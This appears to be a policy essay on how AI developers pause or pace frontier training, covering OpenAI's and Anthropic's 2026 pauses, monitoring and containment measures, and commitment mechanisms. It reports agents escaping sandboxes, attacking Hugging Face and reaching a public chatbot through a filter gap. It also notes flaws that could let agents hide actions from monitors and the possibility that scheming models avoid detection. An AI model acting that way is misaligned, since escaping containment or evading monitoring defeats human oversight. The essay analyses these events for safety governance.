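After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had "Critical" cyber capabilities, meaning the ability to devise and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's own rules then required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports.

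On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI used the time mostly to make its research computers harder to break out of and to extend its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. This lasting use of resources for safety may matter more than the two weeks.

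The second pause followed another escape. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped that training run. On 25 September it announced a pause in all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and in any other use of them with tools, until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested its defences again by attacking them (IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026)). ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services kept running.

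During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found flaws that OpenAI had not known about. The company fixed them and resumed training on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Instead of restarting the run in which the agent had escaped, it planned a new one with more training against such behaviour.

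OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 20 days in total, and much of its research continued during the first. Greenblatt's Plan C, by comparison, assumes a lead of two to nine months. Most of the safety work also went into containment, which keeps a misaligned model from escaping but doesn't make the next model better aligned. Even so, OpenAI twice stopped some of its most valuable work without a government order, and it expects to do so again.

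Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, considers the first pause a good sign. She argues that pacing AI means taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, however long that is. By that measure, the six days in September could have been enough, but outsiders can't easily tell. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

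Both pauses followed incidents that the company could see. A model that schemed well would avoid causing one, so a company that waits for an incident might never pause for the danger that worries safety researchers most. OpenAI has begun to address this. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases, like those for aircraft or nuclear plants, as a goal. By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company also required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release.

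### Anthropic's record and some abandoned promises

Anthropic had similar trouble and responded similarly. In July and August it reviewed more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which its models had escaped a test environment. 北京商报 reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze some of its reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training. Anthropic later delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

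But companies have also abandoned promises to reserve time or resources for safety. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on aligning superintelligence. It dissolved the team within a year, and one of the team's leaders, Jan Leike, resigned and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

Anthropic promised in 2023 not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards for them. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors carried on. The new policy still says Anthropic would delay development if it led the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. That is close to a promise to use a lead for safety, but Anthropic itself judges whether both conditions are met. Both companies gave up their promises after competition made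 them harder to keep.

### Racing to gain a lead

Some people concerned about AI risk want careful companies to stay at the frontier so that one of them has a lead when it matters. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that a careful company could earn money for alignment research, develop safety practices for others to copy, and give safety-minded people experience and influence. He also argued that a careful company several months ahead could use early human-level AI to do huge amounts of alignment research and, if that failed, to demonstrate the risks. Karnofsky disclosed that his wife is Anthropic's president, and he has since joined the company.

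He also called this the trickiest and potentially most harmful of the four approaches he recommended. A company can always argue that it has to move fast and raise money now to do good later, and he knew of no foolproof way to tell whether its leaders would ever slow down. He thought such a company could avoid speeding up AI much by releasing nothing more advanced than its rivals already had.

Anthropic, which fits his description best, no longer meets that condition. It overtook OpenAI, and its model Claude Mythos was better at hacking than any public model. A leader's advances can also speed up everyone else. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 only about four months after OpenAI introduced the first such models. DeepSeek might have developed one anyway, but knowing that the approach worked probably helped.

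Carlsmith adds that if several developers race to gain a lead they can spend on safety, each may end up with only a small one, because their competition uses up the time they hoped to gain.

A simple calculation shows how the strategy can fail even when the careful company wins:

net gain for safety work = lead × share spent on safety − months by which the race brings dangerous AI nearer

Suppose a careful company gains a six-month lead and uses half of it for safety work, but its efforts make dangerous AI arrive four months sooner. Safety researchers gain three months and lose four, so they are one month worse off. The table shows other cases with a six-month lead. All the numbers are invented.

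| Share of the lead spent | AI comes 2 months sooner | 4 months sooner | 6 months sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −0.5 months | −2.5 months | −4.5 months |
| 50% | +1 month | −1 month | −3 months |
| 75% | +2.5 months | +0.5 months | −1.5 months |
| 100% | +4 months | +2 months | 0 |

Supporters of the strategy can reply that later months are worth more, because AI speeds up safety research more by then. If a month of the lead is worth two earlier months, safety work in the example gains the equivalent of two early months instead of losing one. But if the company has only a 50% chance of gaining the lead, and dangerous AI comes four months sooner either way, safety work again loses one month on average.

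The result depends most on how much one more competitor speeds up the race. If Karnofsky was right that a careful company speeds it up only a little, say by one month, spending half of a six-month lead on safety is clearly worthwhile. His claim was more plausible in 2023, when Anthropic was following OpenAI, than it is for a company at the front.

### Dropping out of the race

A careful leader could instead stop making its AI more capable, let its rivals overtake it, and put everything into safety research. It would then offer its methods to whoever was about to hand control to AI systems. Greenblatt and Larsen call this "self-immolation" in their roadmap.

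They see two main advantages in dropping out. The company could use all its staff and chips for safety, and it would send a message that governments and competitors could hardly dismiss as marketing, because it would be giving up its own position. Carlsmith also mentions moral reasons. A company might refuse to risk destroying humanity even if someone else would take that risk anyway, or might want to act as it hopes every developer in its place would. Greenblatt and Larsen think it quite plausible that dropping out will look like the obviously right choice in hindsight.

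However, rivals might not use the methods, or might use them badly. Greenblatt and Larsen warn companies to be careful with this argument because it conveniently supports staying in the race.

Suppose the risk of AI takeover is 40% if the careful company stays ahead. If it drops out and a rival takes the lead, the risk is 30% if the rival uses the careful company's safety methods and 60% if it doesn't. Dropping out then lowers the risk only if the chance that the rival uses the methods is more than two thirds. These numbers are invented too, but if the rival's choice matters this much, a company thinking of dropping out should probably first work on methods that add little work or delay. A rival in a hurry might accept a safety method that slows its research by 2%, but probably not one that slows it by half.

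The company might also struggle to keep its resources. Its income would fall as customers left for better models, and it would have less money from investors to pay for chips. Its researchers would study weaker systems than the ones about to become dangerous, unless a rival gave them access to its models.

OpenAI promised something similar in its 2018 charter, which committed it to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to artificial general intelligence first. It has never done so. Greenblatt and Larsen think company politics are quite unlikely to allow dropping out, because chief executives will push hard to stay ahead.

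### Committing a leader in advance

A leading developer is more likely to use its lead for safety work if it has made a commitment that it can't easily undo when rivals are close. Most existing commitments are easy to undo or apply mainly to releases rather than development.

| Commitment | Who can weaken it | What happens if the company breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Published triggers | The company | Bad publicity, and perhaps resignations |
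| Outside auditors | Whoever hires them | A critical report |
| OpenAI's board safety committee | The board, within limits agreed with two states | The committee can stop a release |
| California's SB 53 | The company can rewrite its own rules | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | EU lawmakers | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and possible withdrawal from the European market |
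| A licence for training | Lawmakers | A regulator could stop training (no such law exists yet) |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development, or triggers, among the features that companies' published policies share. Typically, a company promises to stop if a model becomes dangerous before the right safeguards are ready. OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows that a trigger can work. The company slowed development when it could not rule out a Critical rating, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September, along with stronger safeguards for release. The process took 25 days. A trigger gains only as much time as the safeguards take to build, and a company in a hurry may decide that weaker ones are enough.

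OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also lets the company's leadership reject its safety advisers' recommendations, though a board committee oversees the decisions. The company can lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, as long as it says so publicly and stays more cautious than the rival. In August OpenAI began rewriting the framework because its models were reaching the highest thresholds (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). OpenAI said it was raising its standards, but it was equally free to lower them.

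METR and Redwood found weaknesses that OpenAI had missed, so outside review is useful even when reviewers have no power. But they couldn't require OpenAI to stop training until they had checked the fixes. The auditors that companies promised to hire under the White House accord won't be able to either. An audit constrains a company only if someone else acts on it, such as a regulator that withholds permission or an insurer that refuses cover.

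SB 53 requires large AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, and they can be fined if they don't. TensorFeed points out that a company can edit a voluntary policy the night before a launch, and says Anthropic supported the law partly so that companies couldn't quietly abandon their practices as competition grew. But under SB 53 a company still writes its own framework, and can change it if it publishes the new version with its reasons. A $1 million fine is also less than the price of one rack of advanced AI servers. The EU's penalties are large enough to matter to any company that wants European customers.

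Neither law requires a leading developer to pause. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with both laws, and the risk processes in it mainly cover models the company has released. They also cover models used only inside the company in some cases, when there is a risk that a model will get around human oversight.

A licence requirement would be the strongest measure. Carlsmith thinks companies should have to prove their next system is safe, with evidence at least as thorough as that provided by builders of aircraft and nuclear plants. He thinks going ahead should be illegal until a neutral body agrees. Amodei's proposed waiting period would be a weaker version. A licence requirement would also make companies less afraid of losing their lead, at least to other American companies, which would face the same rule.

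**A government-run project.** Committing a leader in advance would be harder if the US government took over AI development, because the government would be regulating itself. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes setting in advance the risk levels that would halt development, along with lower levels at which staff would have to report a danger. Technical staff, as well as the project's leaders, could call an emergency pause. Anyone who disagreed with a safety decision could have a representative argue their case without naming them. A board of technical experts would have to approve the training of each new model.

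The board would get its authority from Congress, so that project leaders couldn't simply overrule it. Congress would also have to protect the board's members from dismissal, or a president could disable it by firing them, as Trump did with the federal privacy board.
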